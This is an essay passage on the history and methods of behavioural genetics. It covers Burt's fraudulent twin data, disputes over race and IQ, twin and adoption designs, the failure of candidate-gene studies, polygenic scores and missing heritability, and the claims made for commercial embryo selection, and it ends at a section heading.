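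Practitioners also tell the field's history differently, as a series of improving methods in which disputes play a small part. *Century of Behavioral Genetics at the University of Minnesota* goes from family and adoption studies to whole-genome sequencing. The reviewer in Medical Anthropology Quarterly sides with Panofsky but also warns that readers may wrongly conclude that controversy consumed these researchers' lives. Greenberg (2015) and New Scientist's reviewer both praised Panofsky's *Misbehaving Science*, but both already thought that the field exaggerated the role of genes.

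Behavioural genetics lost credibility with other scientists and some public trust because of the dispute, and in 2014 Panofsky still described fundamental disagreements about its methods. Its institutional support was less affected. The University of Colorado's Institute for Behavioral Genetics, which DeFries joined in 1967 and directed from 1981 to 2001, stayed open throughout.

### Cyril Burt's twins

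Of Jensen's 122 pairs of separated twins, 53 came from Sir Cyril Burt, a British educational psychologist who died in 1971. Leon Kamin, an American psychologist, noticed that Burt had reported the same correlations to three decimal places in several papers, although he had twice added twins to the sample. The added twins would almost certainly have changed at least the last digit. In 1976 the journalist Oliver Gillie reported in the *Sunday Times* that he could find no trace of two women who had supposedly worked with Burt. Burt's official biographer, Leslie Hearnshaw, then concluded that most of Burt's data from after the Second World War were unreliable or fraudulent.

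Books published in 1989 and 1991 defended Burt, but one of the two writers accepted that Burt had often published under assumed names. In 1995 the psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh, who had edited a book covering both sides of the case, agreed with Kamin that Burt had made up data.

Kamin opposed hereditary theories of intelligence on political grounds, which may be why he read Burt more closely than Burt's admirers had, but he was right about Burt's numbers. Burt lost his scientific standing because his evidence proved unreliable, and he has not regained it. The Infinitesimal's *Book Review*, a recent essay on twin research, lists him as "disgraced".

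The Burt affair discredited other twin researchers by association. Jensen still had 69 pairs of twins without Burt's, and other studies of separated twins gave similar results. But the psychologist Earl Hunt argued that the affair led to a general rejection of genetic studies of intelligence and dried up their funding. If he is right, these studies lost scientific and institutional standing, probably until new studies of separated twins began to appear in the 1980s.

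### Money from the Pioneer Fund

Jensen also served on the editorial board of *Neue Anthropologie*, a German neo-Nazi journal, and took money from the Pioneer Fund, whose founder, Wickliffe Draper, was a committed segregationist. The fund supported other psychologists who claimed that races differ genetically in intelligence, notably J. Philippe Rushton in Canada, who later ran it. But it also helped pay for the University of Minnesota's study of twins reared apart, which was not about race.

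The funding helps to explain why a few psychologists could keep studying race when most geneticists avoided the subject. It is not evidence that the Minnesota twins' scores were wrong; a critic would have to show that it influenced which twins the researchers tested or how they analysed the results.

The fund's support did little lasting harm to its recipients' positions. In 1990 the University of Delaware barred Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist, from accepting Pioneer money, but an arbitrator overturned the ban the following year. The effect on public trust has lasted much longer, and in 2023 Distillations still cited the fund's support for Jensen as evidence against him.

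### The conference on genetics and crime

In 1992 the University of Maryland planned a conference on genetic factors in crime, with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH's reviewers had praised the plan, which gave critics of such research a place on the programme. But earlier that year Frederick Goodwin, a senior federal mental health official, had compared violence in inner cities to the behaviour of monkeys in the jungle. Protesters linked the conference to his remarks and feared that the government meant to treat crime by Black Americans as a biological defect, and in July NIH froze the money.

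The organisers appealed and eventually held the conference, with NIH support, in September 1995, though demonstrators interrupted it. Goodwin's remarks and the history of eugenics had been enough to cause a loss of institutional standing that lasted about three years. No finding had failed before this loss, since nobody had yet given a paper.

### *The Bell Curve*

In 1994 the Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein, who had supported Jensen in the 1970s, and the policy analyst Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*. They argued that IQ largely determines who succeeds in America and is substantially heritable. They thought it "highly likely" that both genes and environment contributed to the IQ gap between Black and white Americans, but said they were agnostic about the mix. The book sold hundreds of thousands of copies.

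Block argues that this apparent moderation rests on the same mistake as Jensen's article. Herrnstein and Murray treated the gap as divisible between genes and environment, which makes "some of each" look like the reasonable middle position. But Black Americans might have no genetic disadvantage, or even a genetic advantage that a worse environment more than cancelled out. Block did not say that an advantage was likely, only that heritability among white people, which Herrnstein and Murray put at about 60 per cent, could not rule it out.

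He also explained why a trait can be heritable without being fixed by genes. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable, because nearly all the variation was associated with having two X chromosomes. The heritability fell when men began wearing them too.

Behavioural geneticists were again slow to separate themselves from claims about race. When asked why so few of his colleagues had criticised the book, the geneticist David Botstein said it was "so stupid that it is not rebuttable". Hirsch organised sessions against it, but 52 researchers, about two dozen of them leading behavioural geneticists, signed a statement in the *Wall Street Journal* supporting its general picture of IQ. According to the statement, most experts thought environment was important in racial differences but that genetics "could be involved too". Panofsky reports that people inside and outside the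 field took this as an endorsement of the book's racial claims, although the wording is weaker than that. One signatory told him there were no tools for finding the cause of racial differences.

The dispute reached the Behavior Genetics Association in 1995, when its president, Glayde Whitney, called in his address for research on the genetic causes of racial differences in behaviour, including crime. Several people walked out. Pierre Roubertoux, the incoming president, and Wim Crusio, both mouse researchers, resigned from the board when it refused to censure Whitney. Most of those who stayed defended his freedom to speak, even if they were angry with him. Nicholas Martin, a twin researcher, complained that members' efforts to keep out of politics had been "blown in one evening by one insensitive person".

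*The Bell Curve* made behavioural genetics better known but less trusted. The field's institutes stayed open and its funding continued, but the damage to its public reputation has lasted for decades. As late as 2023, Distillations discussed how the field had become "a haven for race science".

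## How twin, adoption and DNA studies restored the field's evidence

While the public argued about race and IQ, most behavioural geneticists were studying why people within one population differ in personality, ability and mental health. Galton had never managed to separate the effects of heredity from those of the home. From the 1960s researchers tried to do so with better studies of twins and adopted children, and after 2000 they turned to DNA. They established that genes influence almost every kind of behaviour they measured, but in 2026 they were still arguing about how much.

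### The classical twin design

In the classical twin design, researchers use twins who grew up together to divide the variation in a trait into three parts. *A* is the heritability, *C* is the share due to surroundings that make children of one family alike, and *E* is everything else, including accidents and measurement errors. Identical twins share all of *A* and fraternal twins share half of it on average, so:

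identical twins' correlation = *A* + *C*

fraternal twins' correlation = ½*A* + *C*

With correlations of 0.80 for identical twins and 0.50 for fraternal twins, the gap of 0.30 is half of *A*, so heritability is twice that, or 0.60. The shared environment accounts for 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, and the remaining 0.20 comes from whatever makes identical twins differ.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev calls this design "deceptively simple" in *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, on his blog The Infinitesimal. Small errors matter because the formula doubles them. If people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and this raises the identical twins' correlation from 0.75 to 0.80, the formula gives a heritability of 0.60 when the true value is 0.50. People also tend to choose partners like themselves, which makes heritability look too low because fraternal twins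 then share more than half of the relevant variants and their correlation rises.

Critics have concentrated on the assumption of equal environments. Parents dress identical twins alike more often than fraternal twins, and identical twins spend more time together, but this biases the estimate only if it affects the trait being studied. One way to check is to find parents who wrongly believe that their identical twins are fraternal. If similar treatment made twins alike, these twins should resemble each other less than other identical twins do. In 1993 the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and colleagues found no such effect on five psychiatric disorders. The test is useful but limited, because twins who look the same may get similar treatment from teachers and friends whatever their parents believe.

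Findings from twins may also not apply well to other families. Researchers using the classical twin design in 982 German families estimated that shared environment accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in education. A model that included other relatives and allowed for people choosing similar partners lowered the estimate to 26 per cent, and 16 of those 26 points came from surroundings that only twins shared.

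### Adoption studies of schizophrenia

After the Second World War, many psychiatrists blamed schizophrenia on cold or confusing mothers. Twin studies could not fully test this claim because twins have the same mother, but adoption separates the parent who passes on the genes from the parent who raises the child.

In 1966 the psychiatrist Leonard Heston traced 47 adults who had been separated within days of birth from mothers who were patients with schizophrenia in Oregon's state hospitals. He compared them with 50 adults, also separated at birth, whose mothers had no record of mental illness. Five of the 47 had developed schizophrenia, compared with none of the 50. If the mother's illness made no difference, all five cases would fall in the first group by chance only about once in 42 times.

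Heston's sample was small, and his design could not rule out harm during pregnancy as a cause. An American and Danish team led by Seymour Kety started instead with adopted people who had become ill. From the records of about 5,500 adoptees in Copenhagen, they picked out 33 with schizophrenia or a similar disorder, matched them with 33 healthy adoptees and searched hospital records for the biological and adoptive relatives of both groups. In 1968 they reported such disorders in 13 of the patients' 150 biological relatives (8.7 per cent) and 3 of the healthy adoptees' 156 (1.9 per cent). Rates in the two groups' adoptive families hardly differed. Later interviews also found more illness among half-siblings who shared only a father with the patient, which conditions in the womb could not explain.

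Leon Kamin, who had exposed Cyril Burt's figures, objected that the Danish result depended on counting mild and borderline conditions as related to schizophrenia. This was a fair criticism of the 1968 numbers, but the team later found a similar pattern in the rest of Denmark. By then it was difficult to maintain that mothers' behaviour caused schizophrenia.

Twin research helped to explain how people inherit the risk of schizophrenia. In London in the early 1960s, the American psychologist Irving Gottesman and his colleague James Shields carried out the largest twin study of the illness up to that time. In 1967 they proposed that many genes each add a little to a person's risk, and that the illness becomes likely only when the total passes a threshold. This would explain why Ernst Rüdin had found rates far below the 25 per cent expected from a single recessive gene. Genes alone are not sufficient,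 however, since when one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other stays free of it about half the time. Gottesman and Aksel Bertelsen found in 1989 that the healthy twin can still pass the risk on to children.

### Ability, adoption and separated twins

The University of Minnesota became one of the main centres for this work. *A Century of Behavioral Genetics at the University of Minnesota* (Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the psychologists Sandra Scarr and Richard Weinberg tested the IQs of adopted children at about 18, when most earlier researchers had tested younger ones. Biological siblings' IQs correlated at 0.35, but those of adopted children raised in the same home hardly correlated. Many later studies confirmed that the family home's effect on IQ fades as children grow up, while heritability rises. But adoption agencies screen families, so these studies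 include few very poor homes and may miss much of the harm that poverty does.

Scarr also tested Arthur Jensen's hypothesis about race. In 1977 she and her colleagues used 13 blood groups to estimate the African ancestry of each twin in a sample of Black Americans. If genes explained the IQ gap, twins with more African ancestry should have scored lower, but the correlations were weak, from −0.12 to 0.15. In another study, she and Weinberg found that at age 7, 130 Black and biracial children adopted by white middle-class families scored above the average for white children in the area. They scored slightly below the study's 25 white adoptees, and the difference seemed to have grown by age 17. The groups were too small to settle why, and researchers on both sides cited the result as support. Scarr received threats for doing the research.

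In 1979 Thomas Bouchard, a Minnesota psychologist, read a newspaper story about identical twins, both called Jim, who had grown up apart and met at 39. Each had married a Linda and a Betty, smoked the same brand of cigarette and holidayed on the same Florida beach. Such coincidences are weak evidence, because any two American men of the same age will have something odd in common if a reporter compares enough details. Bouchard's tests were more informative. Over the next 20 years his team examined 137 sets of separated twins, identical and fraternal, for the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart.

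Separated identical twins have the same genes but grow up in different homes, so their correlation estimates heritability directly. By 1990, the IQ correlation among the pairs Bouchard had tested averaged 0.75 across three sets of tests. This gave psychologists a replacement for Burt's discredited data. The estimate may still be too high, because agencies often place twins in similar homes, some pairs had met before Bouchard tested them, and pairs who feel alike may be more likely to volunteer.

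In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled 2,748 publications from half a century of twin research, covering 17,804 traits. The studies included more than 14 million twin pairs, though many pairs appeared several times. The average heritability was 49 per cent, and for about two thirds of the traits the data fitted a model with no effect of shared environment. With so many studies, it is very unlikely that chance produced the pattern. But pooling cannot remove a bias that all the studies share, and nearly all of them relied on the assumption of equal environments.

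### How candidate-gene research failed

Twin and adoption studies could not identify any particular gene. From the 1990s many researchers tried to do so with candidate-gene studies. They picked a gene that seemed relevant, such as one involved in the brain's use of serotonin, and checked whether one version was more common in people with depression. By 2013 they had tested almost 200 genes for depression, according to the review *The Genetics of Major Depression*, but few groups' findings agreed.

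Most of the samples were far too small. One pooled analysis in the review combined seven studies of a serotonin receptor gene, with 768 patients and 959 healthy people, and had about a 6 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. An 80 per cent chance would have required a sample of about 56,000. In small samples, only an exaggerated effect is large enough to look significant, so the published effects were mostly exaggerated.

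The standard of proof was also too low. Researchers usually accepted a result if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Testing 20 irrelevant genes at that threshold produces one false positive on average, and journals prefer to publish positive results. Many teams also looked for genes that had an effect only after stress or abuse, which gave them more combinations to test.

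In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019), Richard Border, Matthew Keller and colleagues retested the 18 genes studied most often in connection with depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. According to the abstract, the genes as a set were no more closely associated with depression than other genes, and the earlier findings were probably false positives. Keller cautioned in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019), "We are not saying that depression is not heritable at all."

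Border and Keller worked at Colorado's Institute for Behavioral Genetics, so the most damaging attack on these claims came from inside the field. At Minnesota, William Iacono and colleagues had already failed to replicate any candidate-gene finding for the brain and body measures they studied, and had advised in print against small samples. Behavioural geneticists had been reluctant to criticise one another over race, but were much more willing to over depression, where no outside critics were calling for the whole field to close. Candidate-gene research lost its credibility because its evidence failed, and this did little damage to the rest of behavioural genetics. Some researchers still publish such work. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, covers studies of single genes that supposedly change how exercise affects mood, but describes large effects of this kind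 as unlikely to hold up.

### Genome-wide association studies

A genome-wide association study needs no guess about which genes matter. Researchers measure hundreds of thousands of places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter, and fill in millions more by statistical inference. At each place a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given letter. The researchers then test every variant in turn to see whether people with more copies have more of the trait. With about a million independent tests, the old threshold would produce some 50,000 false positives, so they divide it by a million:

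0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000005

Few single variants predict much, so researchers add them up in a polygenic score. They multiply the number of copies a person has of each variant (*x*) by the variant's estimated effect (*b*):

score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃ + …

Educational attainment, usually measured in years of schooling, became the main test case largely because medical researchers routinely ask participants about their education, so the data already existed for huge numbers of people. Rietveld and colleagues (2013), in *GWAS of 126,559 Individuals Identifies Genetic Variants Associated with Educational Attainment*, searched the DNA of 101,069 people and checked the results in another 25,490. Three variants passed both tests. Each explained about 0.02 per cent of the variation in attainment, and each copy was associated with roughly one month of schooling. A score built from all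 the measured variants explained about 2 per cent.

These tiny effects also explained why candidate-gene studies had failed. Even at the old, lenient threshold, a study needs about 39,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 per cent. Rietveld and colleagues noted that many candidate-gene claims about social traits were for effects more than 100 times larger.

Later studies of education included more people. In *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) analysed about 3 million and recalculated the earlier scores in the same two American samples to make the scores comparable.

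| Year of study | People | Variants found | Variation in schooling explained by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 126,559 | 4 | 2.6% |
| 2016 | 405,072 | 162 | 6.9% |
| 2018 | 1,131,881 | 1,271 | 10.1% |
| 2022 | 3,037,499 | 3,952 | 13.3% |

The count of four for 2013 comes from combining that study's two samples. Between 2018 and 2022, the number of people studied nearly tripled, but the score rose by only about 3 points, so enlarging the sample now improves the score less than it did before.

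In the younger of the two American samples, 7 per cent of people in the lowest tenth of scores had finished college, compared with 71 per cent in the highest tenth. Yet people with the same score varied so much that Okbay and colleagues concluded the score "cannot be used to meaningfully predict an individual's" education. It also works badly for people whose ancestors did not live in Europe, explaining only 1.3 to 2.3 per cent of the variation in education among Americans of African ancestry.

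### Why prediction shrinks within families

A polygenic score can predict schooling without its variants affecting a child's learning. A variant that is more common in a region with good schools will be associated with education even if it has no effect. Parents' genes may also affect a child through the home. Parents with high scores tend to have more education and money, and their children benefit from both as well as inheriting half of each parent's DNA.

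Comparisons within families remove most of this. Which half of a parent's DNA a child receives is a matter of chance, like the draw in a randomised trial. So if two siblings have different scores and the one with the higher score stays longer at school, neither their region nor their parents' income can explain it. Okbay and colleagues applied this idea to about 53,000 people with data on their siblings and 3,500 with data on both parents. Once they controlled for the parents' scores, the effect of a person's own score fell to 0.556 of its original size. The variation that a score explains depends on the square of its effect:

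0.556² = 0.309

Only about 31 per cent of the score's predictive power therefore came from the person's own genes. If that share also holds in the American samples, the 13.3 per cent in the table falls to about 4 per cent. By the same calculation, the person's own genes accounted for 83 per cent of the predictive power for height and 68 per cent for cognitive tests.

Couples also resembled each other genetically far more than their schooling could explain. If people had chosen partners by education alone, the partners' genetic scores should have correlated at about 0.03, but the correlation was 0.175. This is probably partly because people marry within their own region and social class, which again mixes genetic effects with environmental ones.

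Other studies differ on how much prediction falls. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* reports an effect 48 per cent smaller within families for IQ and 49 per cent smaller for English school exam results. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement* (2025), which compares several countries, attributes 10 to 65 per cent of the prediction to environmental confounding. For most other behaviour, the scores predicted little to begin with. In *Towards unified best practices in behavioural and social science genetics*, Straub, Harerimana and colleagues cite the largest family-based study so far, in which scores explained a median of 0.1 per cent of the variation across a range of behavioural traits.

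The effect that remains within families can still depend on social customs, as in Block's example of earrings. For instance, genetic variants that make a child calmer may lengthen schooling only where teachers favour children who sit still.

### The missing heritability

The first genome-wide studies found far too few variants to account for twin estimates, and geneticists called the gap missing heritability. Much of this gap turned out to be a problem of detection. In 2010 Jian Yang and colleagues tested whether strangers who share slightly more DNA are also slightly more alike, rather than looking for individual variants. They estimated that common variants together accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in height. The geneticist Peter Visscher told a meeting at the National Human Genome Research Institute (2019) that most of the heritability was not missing, because the variants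 were present but their individual effects were too small to pass the significance threshold.

In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing heritability of 34 traits in the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated British people, including variants as rare as 1 copy in 10,000. They also estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. On average, DNA accounted for about 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare ones 20. For education, the heritability estimates were 0.347 from DNA and 0.409 from relatives.

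Wainschtein and colleagues found that DNA explained 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from siblings, cousins and other relatives, but those estimates were much lower than twin studies usually give. Their average DNA-based heritability was 28.4 per cent, about half of the 50 to 60 per cent that Gusev gives as typical of twin studies.

Gusev argues in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that twin studies are wrong by a factor of about two. His best evidence comes from methods that use chance differences within families. Siblings share on average half of the DNA that varies between people, but some pairs share more than others, and researchers can check whether those pairs are more alike. A 2025 study of this kind covered 14 traits, and an earlier one in Iceland controlled for parents' DNA. Both put average heritability at about 30 per cent, close to the result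 from whole genomes. Gusev thinks it unlikely that three methods with different weaknesses would agree by accident.

The gap is widest for education. The largest sibling analysis, with about 80,000 pairs, put its heritability at 7.6 per cent, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. That result is compatible with a heritability from zero to about 26 per cent, but not with the usual twin estimate of around 40 per cent. Geography accounts for part of the difference. Before Wainschtein and colleagues adjusted for where people were born, their estimates for education and for a short intelligence test were much higher.

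Supporters of high heritability also claimed victory. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes both sides' celebrations in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, but thinks neither side has won. One argument for the high estimates is that the British database used a brief intelligence test with a reliability of only 0.61. Random errors in a test make heritability look lower, and correcting for them raises the heritability estimate from 0.33 to about 0.55, which is within the range of many twin studies.

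The correction is standard, but it is not enough to defend the twin method as a whole, because the estimates are also low for traits that laboratories measure accurately, such as white blood cell counts. Those traits are also hard for Gusev's side to explain. The usual explanations for inflated twin estimates hardly apply to them, because few people choose a partner by blood count or treat identical twins' blood differently from fraternal twins'.

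The gap between twin and DNA estimates may arise partly because genes have different effects in different surroundings or in combination with other genes. Identical twins share every combination, while more distant relatives share few. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* cites body mass index, which has a heritability of about 0.7 in twins but 0.3 from DNA, compared with about 0.8 and 0.7 for height. Gusev agrees that such interactions may matter for body mass, and a reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* proposes them, together with unequal environments, as the most likely explanation of the gap. But Okbay and colleagues looked for one kind of interaction in education, between the two copies of the same gene, and found practically none.

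The twin estimates for education therefore probably greatly overstate the effect of a person's own genes. The question is still open for IQ, because the within-family studies are small and the tests differ in quality. This difficulty was already apparent in the 1970s, when groups in Birmingham and Hawaii and the sociologist Christopher Jencks explained the same family correlations for test scores in three very different ways. The psychologist John Loehlin traced the disagreement mainly to their assumptions about choice of partners, special twin environments and interactions between gene copies. Researchers can now use DNA data to test some of those assumptions.

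### What revived the field

Psychology began to neglect heredity before the Nazi crimes, so eugenics cannot be the only cause of that neglect. Willoughby and colleagues, who work in the field, give the usual account, in which the reaction against eugenics "chilled genetic research on behavior for decades", until a resurgence in the 1960s. But their own history also shows that the psychologist John B. Watson claimed in 1924 that he could train any healthy infant for any occupation, and that most social scientists in America already rejected hereditary explanations by the 1930s.

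The revival also depended on eugenic money and records. In 1938 Charles Dight, a Minneapolis doctor who had written to Hitler to praise his sterilisation policy, left his estate to the University of Minnesota for a eugenics institute. The university later renamed it and hired the geneticist Sheldon Reed to run it. Reed rejected any role for the state in people's decisions about having children and developed genetic counselling instead. He also based a large study of intellectual disability on family records from the Eugenics Record Office. The institute helped pay for Gottesman's doctoral research on twins.

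Better methods and public funding both contributed to the revival. The twin design was already decades old by 1960, and the first big public grants came before most of the new evidence. NIH awarded Minnesota a training grant in behavioural genetics in 1966, the year of Heston's paper and two years before the first Danish results. Universities in Colorado and Texas soon received similar grants. Medical funders wanted to understand mental illness and later addiction. In the 1980s the National Institute on Drug Abuse noticed that nearly all the biological research it funded used animals. It asked for studies of people, and its money started the Minnesota Twin Family Study.

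Bouchard's difficulties in getting funding suggest how much the medical purpose mattered. His study of separated twins was the most famous in the field, but it was best known for its work on IQ. One reviewer of his proposal to the National Science Foundation wrote that "rejection is the only intellectually defensible course." Bouchard turned to private donors, including the Pioneer Fund, and was at times as much as $60,000 in debt.

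DNA studies brought the field new partners. Customers of the testing company 23andMe and volunteers in the medical database UK Biobank made up almost 90% of the 3 million people in the 2022 education study. Many of its authors were economists, who wanted genetic scores they could control for in studies of schooling and income. They also published plain-language answers to likely questions about what the results did and did not mean. Medical funding restored the field's institutional support first, and the very large samples then did the most to restore its credibility with other scientists.

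### Psychiatry, psychology and sociology

Psychiatrists and psychologists accepted the findings earlier than sociologists did. In 1984, Mark Snyderman and Stanley Rothman surveyed specialists in testing and education. About 660 replied, and those who gave a figure put the heritability of IQ among white Americans at about 60 per cent on average. The survey sampled people who already worked on such subjects, so it is weak evidence about each discipline as a whole. Few surveys compare disciplines directly, and the research that each discipline funds and publishes is a better guide to its views.

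Psychiatric researchers now routinely study heredity in schizophrenia and depression, and they disagree about how large its effects are and how they arise. Genetic explanations are easier to accept there partly because they can relieve families of blame. Reed took up counselling partly because he wanted parents to stop blaming themselves for their children's conditions. Sociologists are warier of genetic explanations of education or income, which may seem to excuse inequality and which compete with sociology's own explanations.

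Sociologists and demographers have nevertheless begun to use the scores, often to study the environment. *Sibship size and the genetic prediction of education* (2026), a working paper from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, uses the education score to examine whether growing up with more siblings changes how much genetic differences between children affect their schooling. Lehti (2026), in the journal *Social Science Research*, reviews similar work on parents' social status and finds the results mixed and inconclusive.

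Some scholars doubt that education is a suitable subject for genetics. In a philosophy dissertation, *The Scope and Limits of Reasoning Practices in Behavioral Genetics*, Wilson (2025) argues that human behavioural geneticists keep asking questions their methods cannot answer clearly, and that experiments on learning in fruit flies have made more progress. But fly experiments cannot explain why some children leave school at sixteen. Straub and colleagues, early-career researchers in the field, defend the use of polygenic scores but want stricter rules for interpreting them. They list public association with eugenics among the work's risks.

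## Embryo selection, race science and the return of the eugenics charge

Larger samples improved the evidence in behavioural genetics but did not end its association with eugenics. Since 2020 the association has come up in disputes over old names, a mass murder and who may use people's DNA data. It has also become a commercial matter, because companies now use the field's results to help parents choose between embryos.

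### Galton's and Pearson's names

University College London set up an inquiry into its history of eugenics in 2018, after news that an honorary lecturer had been hosting private conferences on campus where some speakers discussed race and intelligence. In June 2020 it removed Galton's name from one lecture theatre, and Karl Pearson's from another and from a building. In January 2021 it apologised for its part in promoting eugenics.

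The university was deciding whom to honour and made no judgement about which findings to believe. Its geneticists lost only an awkward name in their address, and it went on teaching correlation and regression.

### Buffalo

On 14 May 2022 a white supremacist shot dead ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. He had just posted a 180-page document online that cited dozens of peer-reviewed studies. According to Scientific American's *A Field at a Crossroads*, some were discredited work from the fringes of academia, but others were mainstream genetics from prestigious journals. In *Counter the weaponization of genetics research by extremists* (2022), Carlson, Henn, the geneticist Sohini Ramachandran and colleagues wrote that they were appalled to find a figure from one of Ramachandran's papers in the document.

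Academic societies issued statements, and Carlson later described a "deluge of commentary" from scientists who attacked the gunman's reading of the research. The gunman may not have read much of it. UCLA Luskin's *Panofsky on Distortion of Science to Further a Racist Agenda* reports that Panofsky noticed ready-made memes from blogs, Reddit and 4chan in the document. Correcting a paper would not take these memes out of circulation.

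The murders are not evidence against the studies. Avoiding research on intelligence would not have protected the researchers, because white nationalists had already been using a 2014 study that Brenna Henn co-authored on the origins of present-day Europeans.

### Who may use the data

NIH stores DNA and health data from many studies and lets outside scientists apply to use them. It discourages "stigmatizing research" that could promote negative stereotypes. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026) describes how one group got round this policy. In 2018 Bryan Pesta, a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied for data on about 9,500 children in Philadelphia, saying he was studying sex differences in brain size. A collaborator had told him by email that this would be "a sneaky way" to get data for studying race and intelligence.

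In 2019 the group published a paper arguing that mixed-race people with more European ancestry were more intelligent, probably for genetic reasons. Sandra Scarr had tested the same idea in 1977 and found only weak correlations. The 2019 paper's only measure of social circumstances was the parents' education, so it could not rule out the effects of family income or discrimination.

NIH ordered Pesta to stop, but about a year later it gave him data from a second study, of more than 11,000 children. NIH suspended his access in 2021, and his university dismissed him in 2022. A federal judge ruled that the university had fired him for misusing restricted data, not for the content of his research. Pesta denies misleading NIH. The group has produced at least 16 papers from the children's data. The Pioneer Fund, which had also supported Arthur Jensen, provided part of the group's money.

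Other researchers complain that NIH's policy blocks legitimate work. James Lee, a psychologist who led the 2018 genome-wide study of education, wrote in *Don't Even Go There* (City Journal, 2022) that NIH had refused him and his colleagues some data on the grounds that studying the genetics of traits such as intelligence was stigmatising, and had sometimes withdrawn permission already given. He said none of the studies compared races or sexes. He also argued that the refusals held back medicine, because low intelligence and little schooling are risk factors for many diseases. The blogger wyclif backed Lee in *How (not) to approach controversial genetics research* and mentioned that Stuart Ritchie, a British researcher, had reported a similar veto.

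Lee did not count the refusals, so it is hard to tell how common they were. But he had found a real weakness. Because officials judge applications largely by their stated purpose, they can reject a scientist who admits to studying intelligence and approve one who claims to be studying brain size. Checking how people use the data afterwards would work better, but in 2025 the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, reported that NIH lacked the resources to do this properly.

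Within weeks of President Trump's return to office in 2025, NIH dropped skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatising research for one large database. This relaxed the policy on race, although Lee had complained about studies unrelated to race.

### The 2025 statement

In June 2025 the Behavior Genetics Association, the field's main society, published its *BGA Statement Against the Misuse of Behavioral Genetics Research* (2025). It condemned any use of the research to support genetic determinism or "erroneous arguments about differences in behavior among socially defined groups". It said that racial categories do not map accurately onto genetic differences, and that most genetic variation is shared across populations. Differences between groups in heritability or polygenic scores may come from technical problems or from different environments. The association also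 said that all complex behaviour is partly heritable, and that people can still change a heritable trait by changing the environment. It said that present knowledge is too limited, and the ethical problems too many, to support efforts to produce "desirable" behaviour through gene editing or embryo selection.

This was a considerable change, since thirty years earlier the same association had refused to censure its president for calling for research on race and crime. Its account of the past is less convincing. The association described eugenics as a misuse of the field's methods and results, but Galton developed several of those methods because he wanted to breed better people. The association also called the racial arguments scientifically invalid and "therefore unethical". This makes the ethical objection depend on the scientific one, so it would be weak against a eugenicist with better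 data.

### How companies rank embryos

In fertility treatment, doctors often create several embryos and transfer one to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Companies including Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus Genomics now also calculate polygenic scores for embryos, as researchers do for adults, and rank the embryos by them. Nucleus offers predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence as well as disease, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026). Some parents pay up to $50,000 for services that include IQ predictions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in UC Davis' *Echoes of Eugenics*.

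In September 2026 Nucleus estimated that the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos would differ by 14.3 IQ points on average. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that the expected gain is about half as large, or 7.2 points, because parents who did not test would get an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one.

The gain depends on the number of embryos, on how much siblings differ and on how well the score predicts those differences. The best of ten embryos will on average score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of the ten. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, they have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points around their family's average, compared with 15 in the whole population. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19 per cent of the variation within families, which gives almost exactly the company's figure:

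1.54 × 10.6 × √0.19 ≈ 7.1 points

A weaker score would produce a smaller gain. Emily Merchant, a historian of science at the University of California, Davis, says the latest education score explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in schooling among siblings. The table shows the gain that would result if a score predicted IQ no better than that.

| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain if the score explains 19% | Expected gain if the score explains 5% |
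|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 IQ points | 1.3 IQ points |
| 5 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 4.4 |

Doubling the number of embryos from 10 to 20 adds at most 1.5 points. The top embryo may also fail to implant, and on Nucleus's figures the second-best of ten would add only about 4.6 points. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, concludes that the method suits people who can produce ten or more viable embryos, which makes it a poor fit for the infertile couples who most need fertility treatment.

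These are averages, and a single family could easily do worse. If a couple has two embryos and the score explains 19 per cent of the variation, the embryo with the higher score will have the higher IQ about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they chose by tossing a coin. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, so it probably works less well for families of other ancestries. Nobody has tracked how children born after this kind of selection do.

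Companies can make a small reduction in disease risk look large by quoting it in relative terms. Choosing embryos by score might cut the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35 per cent, but only about 0.34 per cent of Americans have the disease. The absolute reduction would be 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer case per 830 children.

### Professional bodies and divided geneticists

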